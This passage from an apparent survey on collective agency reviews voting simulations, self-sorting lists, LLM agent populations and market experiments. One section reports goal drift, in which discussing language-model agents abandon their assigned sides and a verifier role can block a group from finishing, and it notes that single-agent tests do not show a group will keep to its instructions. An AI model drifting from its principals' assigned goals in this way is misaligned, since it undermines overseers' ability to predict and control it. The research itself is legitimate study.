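where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ between citizens. The citizen gains from some pollution at home, gains less from each further unit, and suffers from the total. Interventions such as taxes or advocacy lower a.

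The one-agent model treats each country as a single agent whose utility has the same form, with A, B and D in place of a, b and d. The country's best choice is then

q = A/2B − (D/B)Q

A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country. Jørgensen and colleagues trained it on 1,000 sets of interventions and tested it on another 500. For comparison, they used a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels without any intervention. They compared three voting rules:

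- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves.** Citizens report their utilities, payments make honesty their best policy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility.
- **Median voting.** The country adopts the median of the levels that its citizens prefer.
- **Random dictator.** One citizen, drawn at random, decides.

The errors are totals for the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
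|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is mainly a check on the method. A sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so the one-agent model is exactly right and the remaining error comes from the fitting. The result for median voting is more informative because it was not guaranteed in advance. It probably arises because every citizen's preferred level follows the same kind of formula, so the country behaves much like its median voter, even if a different citizen is the median after each intervention.

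Under the random dictator, every decision fits one citizen's preferences perfectly, but the next draw may pick a citizen with different ones. No stable set of preferences predicts the country's decisions well. Part of the error is unavoidable because the draw is random. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude only that the translation is hard to learn under this rule, which does not show that every possible one-agent model would fail.

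### What the voting simulation leaves open

The good scores are weaker evidence of collective agency than they seem, because the model is very flexible. Once D/B is fixed, some value of A/B will reproduce any level of pollution that a country could choose. The network's input also includes the changes to all 1,000 citizens, even those in other countries. If a country polluted more whenever its citizens came to want less pollution, the network could learn this pattern too, and the country would score as a good collective agent with a goal opposed to its citizens' wishes.

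A stricter test would train the network only on changes to a country's own citizens, then have it predict how that country reacts to changes abroad. It would also use a stronger baseline, such as a network that predicts pollution directly without assuming any agents. If that network did equally well, treating countries as agents would not improve the predictions.

The result also depends on which interventions were tested. The simulation lowered the benefit that citizens get from pollution, always by 0.1 or less, but never changed how much they mind total global pollution. It also kept each voting rule fixed, so a model that passes under these conditions could fail when a government reforms its elections. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that a country's utility has the same form as a citizen's, which is convenient in a simulation but may not hold for a real group. In markets, for example,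 a group of rational buyers need not behave like one rational buyer.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that favours simplicity over realism. They also note that their models describe groups that have settled into a solution, whereas agents that are still learning can cycle through strategies indefinitely. They discuss groups of language models but do not test any. The framework's main contribution is therefore the requirement that a one-agent model predict the results of interventions. A system's owner can apply that requirement to changes they might make, such as rewriting a prompt or removing an agent.

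### Agents made of smaller agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as companies and their departments. Like Jørgensen and colleagues, Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance as a working test of whether a group is an agent. Kulveit also wants the theory to describe each level's beliefs and its goals about the other levels, such as a company wanting its employees to be more loyal. It should also be able to express whether the whole treats its parts kindly. Kulveit compares this to the study of conflict before game theory, when people knew a lot about war and board games but had no common mathematics for them.

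One reader responded with a simple test, in which a decision counts as intended only if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the *unique* best choice. This excludes constant utilities, which make every choice equally good. Under this test, two agents can each have intentions while the pair has none. For example, two players who each toss a fair coin can pass individually, because randomising is sensible for someone who expects the opponent to react to their choice. They fail as a pair because a single agent in control of both coins could always do at least as well by choosing the result.

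Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether every member would gain by joining a larger agent. They describe an agent as a set of probabilities for different outcomes, and treat the logarithm of each probability as the outcome's value to that agent. Two common ways to combine such agents are a *linear pool*, which averages their probabilities, and a *logarithmic pool*, which raises each probability to a power that reflects the member's weight, multiplies the members' results for each outcome, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

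In the following invented example, two agents with equal weight disagree about an old module, but both lean strongly towards asking the owner.

| | Keep the module | Delete it | Ask the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Agent 2 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

Acting alone, each agent has an average value of −0.36. The linear pool lowers this to −0.45 because it makes each agent's least favoured outcome more likely. The logarithmic pool raises it to −0.32 because it makes the compromise more likely. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others, and point out that it amounts to choosing a random dictator. Logarithmic pooling can benefit all members, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the pool lies between the members' probabilities,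 and they have no third option to compromise on.

The theory describes when a coalition would be attractive to its members, not whether a group acts as one agent. The three employees who buy the guard act as a group although all of them oppose the purchase. Treating probabilities as values is also questionable outside the setting Lee and colleagues had in mind, competing tendencies inside a single neural network. Developers train such networks to give high probabilities to their training text, so the logarithm of the probability is a natural measure of success. In other settings, an agent may expect an outcome, such as a server failure, without wanting it.

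### Groups that seem to infer

Other accounts use *active inference*, a theory in which an agent acts to make its observations match its expectations, which include its preferences. An agent's boundary is its *Markov blanket*, the set of states that statistically connect its interior to the outside world. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) extends this to groups. The states that face the outside world become the group's blanket, and the states through which members affect one another become part of the group's interior.

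A Markov blanket is a clear way to draw a boundary around a group, but having such a boundary does not make the group an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026) rejects the idea that any system with a Markov blanket is alive, autonomous or an agent. It treats Markov blankets as a way of redescribing a system whose agency must be established on other grounds.

In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) studied a group's model of the world. They simulated a group of agents that repeatedly chose among three slot machines, then fitted a single-agent model to the group's choices, as psychologists do with human subjects. Even in this simple task, the group's model was related to the members' models, but not in a simple way. An observer who knows every member's preferences may therefore still have to measure the group's. Waade and colleagues fixed the group's boundary in advance, and their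 method requires the observer to know what the group observes and does, which may be the hardest part of applying it to a team of AI agents with shared notes and many tools.

*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated schools of fish, based on an earlier model of golden shiners. These fish prefer the dark, but none of them can tell which direction is darker. In the model, each fish swims more slowly in darker water and responds to its neighbours, yet larger schools are better at staying in the dark.

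Heins showed that the fishes' speeds contain the missing information. The slower of two fish is probably in darker water, so comparing their speeds indicates how the light changes along the line between them. A third fish off that line supplies the other dimension. Heins combined these differences to estimate, for the whole school, the direction in which the water gets darker, along with a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. An estimate scored 1 if its direction was exactly right and 0 if it was at right angles to the correct one. The average score was 0.97 for schools of 64 fish but only 0.54 for schools of 256, which cover so much water that the direction varies from one part to another. In large schools, the estimates from smaller patches were also overconfident. With 128 fish, their squared errors were about three times as large as the stated uncertainty implied.

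Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish in the data used for the calculation, without changing how the fish swam. The accuracy of the estimates fell to almost zero, so they depend on which fish is slow. This shows that an observer can extract the direction from the school, but Heins treats the idea that the school's own movements carry out the inference as a hypothesis. An experimenter could test this more directly by slowing the fish on one side of a simulated school in evenly lit water. If the school turned towards that side as sharply as the estimate predicts, the one-agent description would have predicted the effect of intervening on the members.

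## Experiments on sorting programs and groups of language models

A researcher who builds an artificial group knows every rule or prompt in it, and can check whether any member already contains the group's goal. Experiments on such groups can show three things. *Coordination* means that the members' actions fit together. A group has a *stable preference* if it settles on the same option across runs more often than chance would produce. *Recovery*, the only one of the three that matches the definition of goal-directedness, means that the group reaches or returns to a certain state despite interference.

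### Lists that sort themselves

In an ordinary sorting program, one procedure sees the whole list and moves the numbers until they are in order. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, removed this central procedure and gave each of 100 numbers its own copy of a simple rule. They compared three rules:

- **Bubble.** An element swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
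- **Insertion.** An element swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger and everything to the left is already in order.
- **Selection.** Each element has a target position, at first the far left. It swaps with the number there if that number is larger, and otherwise moves its target one place to the right.

All three rules sorted the list. No element stored the order of the whole list, but each rule contained a local version of that order, since smaller numbers always go left.

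Zhang and colleagues then damaged some elements by freezing them. A "movable" frozen element never starts a swap, but other elements can swap with it. An "immovable" one stays where it is. The table gives the average number of elements left out of order at the end.

| Rule | Type of damage | 1 frozen element | 2 frozen | 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection | Movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
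| Bubble | Immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection | Immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than conventional programs facing the same damage. They came close to the usual end state even though some of their elements had failed, which is evidence of recovery. Bubble was the best of the three rules when other elements could push the frozen ones and the worst when they could not, so testing only one kind of damage would have given a misleading ranking. The programmers wrote the goal into every element.

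### Does a list ever take a detour?

Zhang and colleagues also report *delayed gratification*, in which a system moves away from its goal for a while and gets closer later. This ability would set the lists apart from the ball in the bowl. They define sortedness as the share of elements that are larger than the element to their left. Whenever sortedness falls and then rises again, they calculate

D = (rise − fall) / fall

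If sortedness falls by 2 points and then rises by 5, D is 1.5. Under the bubble rule, the average D increased from 0.24 with no frozen elements to 0.37 with three. Under the insertion rule, it increased from 1.10 to 1.19. There was no clear trend under the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bubble and insertion rules backtrack in response to obstacles rather than at random.

The backtracking depends on how one measures progress. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. The bubble rule can swap the 4 and the 1 to give 2, 1, 4, 3, which has only one neighbouring pair in order, so sortedness has fallen. But among all pairs of numbers, not just neighbours, the number in the wrong order has fallen from three to two.

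The same holds for every swap under the bubble and insertion rules, because each one exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order and so removes exactly one wrong pair, whether or not other elements are frozen. The swap counts in the experiment fit this. A random list of 100 numbers has 2,475 wrong pairs on average, and the undamaged lists took an average of 2,449 swaps under the bubble rule and 2,483 under the insertion rule. Measured by wrong pairs, these lists never moved further from sorted order, and they are as short-sighted as the ball.

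### Clusters that nobody programmed

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each element one of two rules at random. The mixed lists still sorted themselves completely. On the way, elements with the same rule ended up next to each other unusually often, although no rule refers to the rule that another element follows. The share of neighbours with matching rules was 0.5 at the start and at the end, and higher in between. As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave the elements two different labels but the same rule.

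| Mixture | Peak share of matching neighbours | Peak in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Insertion and selection | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The control values are above 0.5 probably because the highest point of any run includes some luck. The real effect is therefore between 4 and 12 percentage points, smaller than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

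Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in speed could explain the clustering. A list that uses only the selection rule needs about 1,096 swaps, less than half as many as with either of the other two rules. Selection elements would therefore reach their part of the list early and sit together until the slower elements arrived. The bubble and insertion rules are about equally fast, and the mixture of those two clustered least. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with lists that contained each number from 1 to 10 ten times, so that sorting did not have to break up the clusters. In both mixtures that included selection, the clusters lasted until the end. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, clustering peaked after 13 per cent of the run.

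They nevertheless suggest that the lists may aim for a particular amount of clustering, such as 0.69. But a consistent average need not be a target. For example, rolls of a die average about 3.5 in the long run, even though later rolls don't compensate for a run of sixes.

Two controls would help to decide whether the clustering is a goal or a by-product. The first gives every element the same rule but lets half of them act only half as often. If the fast and slow elements cluster as strongly as the mixed ones did, the difference in speed is enough to explain the clustering. The second is a perturbation test, which takes a sorted list with repeated numbers and swaps equal numbers that follow different rules, breaking up the clusters but keeping the numerical order. This test is unnecessary because none of the rules swaps equal numbers, so the clusters could not form again. By contrast, a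 list that follows the bubble rule would restore its numerical order after any shuffle, so the order is a goal in the minimal sense, while the clustering is very probably a by-product.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed elements that sort into ascending order with elements that sort into descending order. Lists that started about 50 per cent sorted settled at 42.5, 73.7 or 38.3 per cent, depending on the sorting rules. No element's rule sets any of these values as a target. An observer who saw only the final state might mistake it for the group's goal, though it results from a stalemate between elements with opposite goals. An observer could make the same mistake about a team of coding agents in which some members delete a module and others restore it.

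### Synergy in a guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of language models a task that requires members to behave differently from one another. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. If all ten named the same number, their total would be a multiple of ten, so they could not reach a target of 203.

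Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

To find out whether a group was more than ten separate guessers, Riedl measured *synergy*, the information about the future that a group carries jointly and no member carries alone. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and a lamp lights up in the next round if their choices differ. Each choice alone carries 0 bits of information about the lamp, because someone who knows only that choice still has a 50 per cent chance of predicting it. Knowing both choices makes the prediction certain, so the pair carries 1 bit, all of it synergy. If the two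 agents always made the same choice and the lamp copied it, either choice alone would give the full bit, which would then be *redundancy*. In general, the information a pair carries about the future is the sum of the information unique to each member, their redundancy and their synergy.

Riedl calculated the synergy between pairs of agents and also a measure for the whole group:

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum of I(X now; V next) over all agents

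V is the group's error, X is one agent's contribution, and I is the information that the first quantity carries about the second. If S is positive, the group's error carries more information about its own next value than the sum of what each agent's contribution carries separately. The measure can miss synergy because it subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. A third measure was how well three agents together predict the next error.

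Short records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl used several null models. One exchanges guesses between agents within a round, which removes any lasting roles. Another shuffles blocks of rounds, which disrupts how agents respond to one another over time. A third replaces the agents with a program that guesses the midpoint.

Across all groups combined, synergy was higher than in the shuffled data. The evidence for any single group was much weaker. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the usual 5 per cent significance test, no more than chance would produce. On the pair measure, 37 per cent of groups passed with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the third prompt.

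The choice of null model could also reverse the result. Riedl repeated the pair analysis with guesses sorted into three size classes instead of two. Compared with the mechanical guessers, only groups with the third prompt showed synergy. When Riedl removed steady trends over time and compared the groups with shuffled data, only groups with the third prompt failed to show synergy. Riedl reasonably considers the comparison with mechanical guessers stricter, because it removes everything that agents could achieve by following the feedback independently.

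The third measure gave clearer results. Three agents together carried almost no information about the group's next error with the first two prompts, but a significant amount with the third. Adding a third agent to the best pair provided almost no extra information, so the groups seem to have relied on alignment between pairs rather than more complex arrangements. Groups with the third prompt were still not significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, whereas groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

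The study shows that the groups coordinated. Synergy measures how integrated a group is, which is different from whether it has a goal. The lamp and its two random choosers have maximum synergy but no goal, and Riedl similarly warns that such structure also arises in very simple systems. Conversely, ten thermostats that each read the temperature of the same room hold it steady using almost entirely redundant information. The goal in the guessing game came from the prompt, and the third prompt asked for the complementary behaviour that the measures were meant to detect.

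The game also ended as soon as a group hit the target, so it could not show whether the group would return to it. A researcher could let the groups continue, then secretly change the target or fix one agent's guess at 50, and count the rounds until the total matched the target again.

### Conventions in populations of models

Other experiments do not prescribe an outcome. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same one and losing 50 otherwise. Each agent could see its last five rounds. The prompt did not mention the population, and agents were rewarded only for agreeing with their current partner.

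The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, are now outdated, but the experiment's design is still useful. Each population agreed on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also agreed.

Populations settled on some letters much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and tested single agents with every likely memory. Llama 3.1 70B agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in the first round, 48.7 per cent in the second and 56.3 per cent in the third. In the full game, agents then met M more often in successful rounds, which reinforced that choice until the whole population used it.

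The bias came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. So the individual agents were unbiased only before the game began. A test of one agent can find the source of the group's preference only if the agent is given a realistic history instead of an empty memory.

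Agreement alone would not have shown that the agents had a preference. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) provides a null model in which agents have no favourite. Each message is a random sample from the speaker's current leanings, and the listener shifts towards whatever it hears. The next agent therefore treats an accidental early choice as evidence, and chance alone can lead the population to agree. Tanaka calls this *memetic drift*, after genetic drift.

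A slight bias changes the odds. In Tanaka's model with two names, the favoured name wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α))

where N is the number of agents, m is the number of names in each message, h is the strength of the bias and α is how far a listener shifts each time. Suppose that each message contains one name, that α is 0.5 and that the bias raises the odds of saying one name by 1 per cent. That name then wins in 55 per cent of populations of 10 agents, 88 per cent of populations of 100 and practically every population of 1,000. Tanaka found the same pattern with GPT-4o. The winner varied from run to run among 8 agents, but with 800 agents the same name won consistently.

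*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a similar increase. For one word, the collective bias rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 as the population grew. A preference can therefore go unnoticed in a small pilot even though it would appear every time in a larger deployment of the same model. A single run of any size cannot show whether an outcome reflects a preference or chance, so the owner of a group has to restart it many times and count how often each outcome wins.

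Random pairing also makes agreement easier than in many real groups. When agents interacted over networks in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), only a minority of runs reached a single convention within 400 rounds.

### Overturning a convention

Once a population had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. If there were enough of them, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of a Llama 3 population (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent of a Llama 2 population. Earlier experiments with people had suggested about 25 per cent. A convention was harder to overturn if the model already tended to favour it. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter moved to the stronger one without any added agents.

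Changing a group's convention with committed agents looks like the flatworm experiments, in which a temporary treatment changed the number of heads the tissue would later rebuild. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe groups of cells as networks that store patterns for whole organs and work to restore them after injury. A group of agents likewise stores its convention jointly, and an outsider can change it. But the committed agents stayed in the population, whereas the octanol had left the worms long before the second cut. To complete the comparison, an experimenter would have to remove the committed agents and then disturb the new convention.

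After a failed round, a Llama 3.1 agent switched to its partner's letter about 97 per cent of the time, and after a successful round it kept its letter about 99 per cent of the time. These rates suggest that an agent would probably return to the group's letter within a round or two if the experimenter erased its memory. In the replacement test proposed for ant colonies, the convention should survive if fresh copies replaced the agents one at a time. If they replaced all the agents at once, the population would probably choose a letter again according to its bias.

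As it stands, the experiment shows a stable group preference for certain letters and a convention that outsiders can change. The spontaneous switch in Llama 3.1 comes closest to recovery, since the population reached the same state from an unfavourable start, but a ball that rolls out of a shallow hollow into a deeper one does the same. Flint Ashery and colleagues use a similar picture when they compare the basins of the two conventions.

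Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data, and that agreement is trivial if agents repeat whatever worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models what they were playing, and all of them described a game between two players, not a population. They also pointed out that pairs that kept their first shared letter would block wider agreement, and that models replaying a known result should not abandon an established convention. These are good answers to the claim that the models reproduced a remembered outcome. The uneven reactions to Q and M must still come from training, so the data influenced which convention won even if it did not determine it.

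Agreement on a letter is also much weaker than a shared standard of conduct. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) uses the word "norm" only when members expect others to act in a certain way and also believe that they ought to. It recommends measuring both expectations separately from behaviour.

### Assigned goals under discussion

Owners of AI groups usually assign goals, so it matters whether agents keep those goals when they interact with other agents. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *goal drift* for cases in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. In a group, this can happen when an agent puts its own role ahead of the group's goal. For example, a verifier that accepts only answers beyond all doubt may prevent the group from ever finishing.

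In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) assigned agents a side on a contested policy issue and measured their positions with a fixed questionnaire. In all five models tested without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. When agents discussed the issue, the result depended on the model. GPT-4.1 agents stayed in separate camps, Claude Sonnet 5 agents partly did, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents gave up their camps. The pattern held with twice as many agents, with twice as many rounds and on a second issue.

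The comparison with isolated agents is strong evidence that interaction caused the drift. An overseer therefore cannot infer from tests of single agents that a group will keep to its instructions. The result does not show that the groups acquired a goal of their own, because agents that simply accommodate one another would also leave their camps. There would be a case for a group goal if the experimenter moved half the members back to their original sides and the group returned to the same position, and did so in many fresh runs. Jørgensen and colleagues would similarly ask that a one-agent model predict what the group does after such interventions.

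*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) provides some evidence on recovery. It examined teams of language models whose members answered a question independently and then discussed it. In one set of conditions, the first majority was wrong in 172 cases, and the team reached the right answer in 49 of them (28 per cent). Discussion also turned 18 per cent of correct majorities into wrong ones. The second rate is needed to interpret the first, because a team that changed its mind at random would also correct some errors.

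The teams did recover, but only to a limited extent. In the successful case the study describes in detail, one of three agents had the right answer from the start and persuaded the others. The researchers also wrote a rule that reopened the discussion whenever the agents' reasons diverged, even if their answers agreed, so part of the correction came from outside the agents. The same rule sometimes led a team away from a correct answer.

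### Losing and replacing members

A group that pursues a goal should be able to compensate when a member fails. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different language models in a group chat to plan a food delivery app. An eighth participant, DeepSeek R1, was no longer in service and answered every message with an error notice. Nobody had assigned roles or told the models what to do about failures.

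In 6 of the 21 basic runs, the other agents responded to the failure of one agent. In 8 of the 13 responses they only noted its absence, in 2 they took over its tasks, and in 3 they redistributed them. Agents working alone never responded this way, and neither did groups with an empty system prompt. Groups whose prompt left out only the list of other agents did, so the models did not need to be told who else was in the chat.

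This is occasional coordination, and it is much weaker evidence than the frozen elements provided. The eighth member had never worked, so the group lost nothing it had relied on. El Kandoussi also did not measure plan quality, so the study cannot show whether the responses brought the group back to its goal. A better test would remove a member halfway through and compare the finished plan with those of intact groups.

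*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) went further by replacing members over many rounds. Each new agent inherited a slightly altered copy of an existing agent's prompt, so the researchers could trace every agent back to a founder. The study compared two kinds of market selection, one based on accuracy and one on tokens (the units of text a model processes), with a neutral condition.

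| Condition | Average share of the final population descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|
| Token market | 93% |
| Accuracy market | 47% |
| Neutral | 32% |

In 8 of 10 runs of the token market, the whole final population came from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Without the neutral condition for comparison, even a 32 per cent share might have looked like the result of selection.

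These populations developed a stable composition under market pressure, but nobody tested whether they would resist changes to it. An experimenter could test this by reversing what the market rewards after one lineage has taken over. If the prompts then evolved in the new direction, the market would have been directing the population's evolution all along.

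## Markets and pricing algorithms

A market can change what its members do without having a goal of its own. It counts as a collective agent only if a model that assigns it a goal, such as reaching a certain price or maximizing the gains from trade, predicts its response to a disturbance better than a model of separate traders does.

### Prices that settle

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) divided students into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer had a card showing the highest price they could pay for a unit, each seller had one showing the lowest price they could accept, and nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, the students called out bids and offers, which anyone on the other side could accept. Smith then reopened the market with the same cards, as if for a new day.

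Economic theory predicts that the price will move to *equilibrium*, where buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. In a hypothetical market, three buyers value a unit at $10, $8 and $3, and three sellers have costs of $2, $4 and $9. At any price between $4 and $8, two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade. Together they gain (10 + 8) − (2 + 4) = $12, the largest total gain possible in this market.

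The table gives the average price in successive trading periods for some of Smith's sessions.

| Session | Equilibrium | Average price in each period |
|---|---|---|
| First session | $2.00 | 1.80, 1.86, 2.02, 2.03, 2.03 |
| Many traders with limits near equilibrium | $3.425 | 3.47, 3.43, 3.42 |
| Sellers with much more to gain than buyers | $3.40 | 2.12, 2.91, 3.23, 3.32, 3.33, 3.34 |
| Graduate students | $3.125 | 3.12, 3.13, 3.11, 3.12 |
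| The same students after demand rose | $3.45 | 3.68, 3.52 |
| All sellers with the same minimum | $3.10 | 3.53, 3.37, 3.32, 3.32 |

In market experiments with students, prices usually approached equilibrium, whether they started above or below it. According to Econlib's *Experimental Economics*, the students produced this outcome although none of them wanted it.

The graduate students' session shows that the market had no fixed target price. When Smith gave the buyers new cards, the price overshot and then approached the new equilibrium instead of returning to $3.125. When a price recovers after a large forced sale, it probably does so because the sale left most traders' costs and values unchanged.

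A more abstract goal could pass this test. Smith adds up what all willing buyers and sellers would gain at a given price if they could all trade, and shows that this total is smallest at equilibrium. In the invented market, the total is $12 at a price of $6 but $13 at $3 or $9. Smith therefore describes the market as if it sought to minimise this total, and even writes of its "abstract teleological goal".

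The description is mathematically correct, but it is weak evidence of a goal. Smith compares the market to an electric circuit, where currents divide in the way that wastes the least energy as heat, and few people would say that a circuit is trying to save energy. Smith also notes that economists can restate any equilibrium as the maximum or minimum of something.

The session in which all sellers had the same minimum looked more like resistance. The price stayed about 20 cents above equilibrium, even after Smith reduced demand. In a later session with the same cards, Smith paid the students their profits plus, it seems, five cents per trade. By the third period every trade was at $3.10. The sellers had apparently been reluctant to trade for no profit, rather than defending a higher price. Other departures from equilibrium last longer. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports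 that prices consistently moved away from equilibrium when some traders had market power, the ability to influence the price on their own.

### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs had no memory and no aim. Their only restriction was a budget rule that stopped buyers from paying more than a unit was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than its cost. These markets achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, nearly as much as markets of people achieve.

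The invented market shows how the budget rule does this. A randomly chosen buyer and seller meet, the buyer bids anything from zero up to the unit's value, and the seller asks for anything from the cost up to $10. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and meetings continue until no profitable trade is left. Only two trades can reduce the total gain, the one between the $10 buyer and the $9 seller and the one between the $3 buyer and the $2 seller. Each needs a price within a one-dollar range, whereas the useful trades have ranges of four to eight dollars and are therefore much more likely to happen first. On average, this market achieves 94 per cent of the $12. Without the budget rule, all six traders would eventually trade, and the total would be 21 − 15 = $6, or 50 per cent.

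The random traders provide a null model for markets. They reach nearly the same efficiency as people, so high efficiency is almost no evidence that a market of people has a collective goal. Recovery after a disturbance is weak evidence for the same reason. If an experimenter raises the buyers' values, random buyers can bid higher, so the average price rises towards the new equilibrium without anyone correcting an error.

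According to *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, prices were significantly more volatile in the random markets than in the markets with Smith's students. The random traders could not learn from earlier trades, whereas the students evidently did. Each student could learn separately which bids others accepted, so this difference does not require a collective goal either.

Later work limits how far the result applies. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated it and found that it depends crucially on a detail of the trading rules. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed the assumption that traders who have not yet traded can draw new random prices. The budget rule was then no longer enough to make the market efficient, and learning helped a great deal. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, also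 concludes that traders' intelligence has little effect on some market outcomes but matters for others. The null model for a particular market therefore has to follow that market's rules.

### Buyers who do not add up to one buyer

Economists often represent all the consumers in an economy by a single representative consumer with stable preferences. If this simplification were generally valid, the buyers in a market would count as a collective agent in the sense of Jørgensen and colleagues, because one agent could represent them all.

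Two buyers are enough to show the difficulty. Each has 4 units of money to spend on bread and cheese. The first always buys two loaves and spends any money left on cheese. The second always buys two cheeses and spends any money left on bread.

| | Bread costs 2, cheese costs 1 | Bread costs 1, cheese costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 2 bread, 0 cheese | 2 bread, 1 cheese |
| Buyer 2 | 1 bread, 2 cheese | 0 bread, 2 cheese |
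| Together | 3 bread, 2 cheese | 2 bread, 3 cheese |

Both buyers are consistent. The first chooses two loaves and a cheese when two loaves alone would also be affordable. At the other prices, the first buyer chooses two loaves alone, but this doesn't contradict the earlier choice because the larger basket would cost 5, which is over budget. The same is true of the second buyer, with bread and cheese swapped.

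The two buyers together have 8 to spend. When a loaf costs 2 and a cheese costs 1, they buy three loaves and two cheeses, although two loaves and three cheeses would cost only 7. When the prices are swapped, they buy two loaves and three cheeses, although three loaves and two cheeses would again cost only 7. A single buyer who did this would break a basic rule of consistent choice, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, by choosing each basket over the other when both were affordable. The pair buys more bread when bread is expensive, because cheap cheese leaves the second buyer with money for a loaf.

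In the 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how general the problem is. They studied *excess demand*, which is what consumers want to have at given prices minus what they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties carry over from individual consumers to the total:

- It changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change.
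- Its total value is always zero, because people can buy only as much as they can pay for.
- It stays the same if all prices double, because only relative prices matter.

Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, some economy of perfectly rational consumers has that function as its excess demand, as long as no price is too close to zero. An economy can therefore have several equilibria, or equilibria from which prices move away after a small disturbance. Kirman and a colleague proved that the result still holds if all consumers have the same preferences and almost the same income.

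The main exception goes back to the economist W. M. Gorman in 1953. Suppose each consumer's purchases at prices p have the form

purchases = aᵢ(p) + b(p) × income

where aᵢ can differ between consumers but b must be the same for all of them. Everyone then spends an extra dollar in the same way, so total purchases depend only on total income and not on who has it. One consumer with the total income would make the same purchases. The two buyers above violate this condition, because the first would spend an extra dollar on cheese and the second would spend it on bread. Kirman calls the known conditions of this kind so special that few economists would consider them plausible. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, likewise find that a representative who inherits the structure of the population's preferences can exist only under strong restrictions on what individuals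 want.

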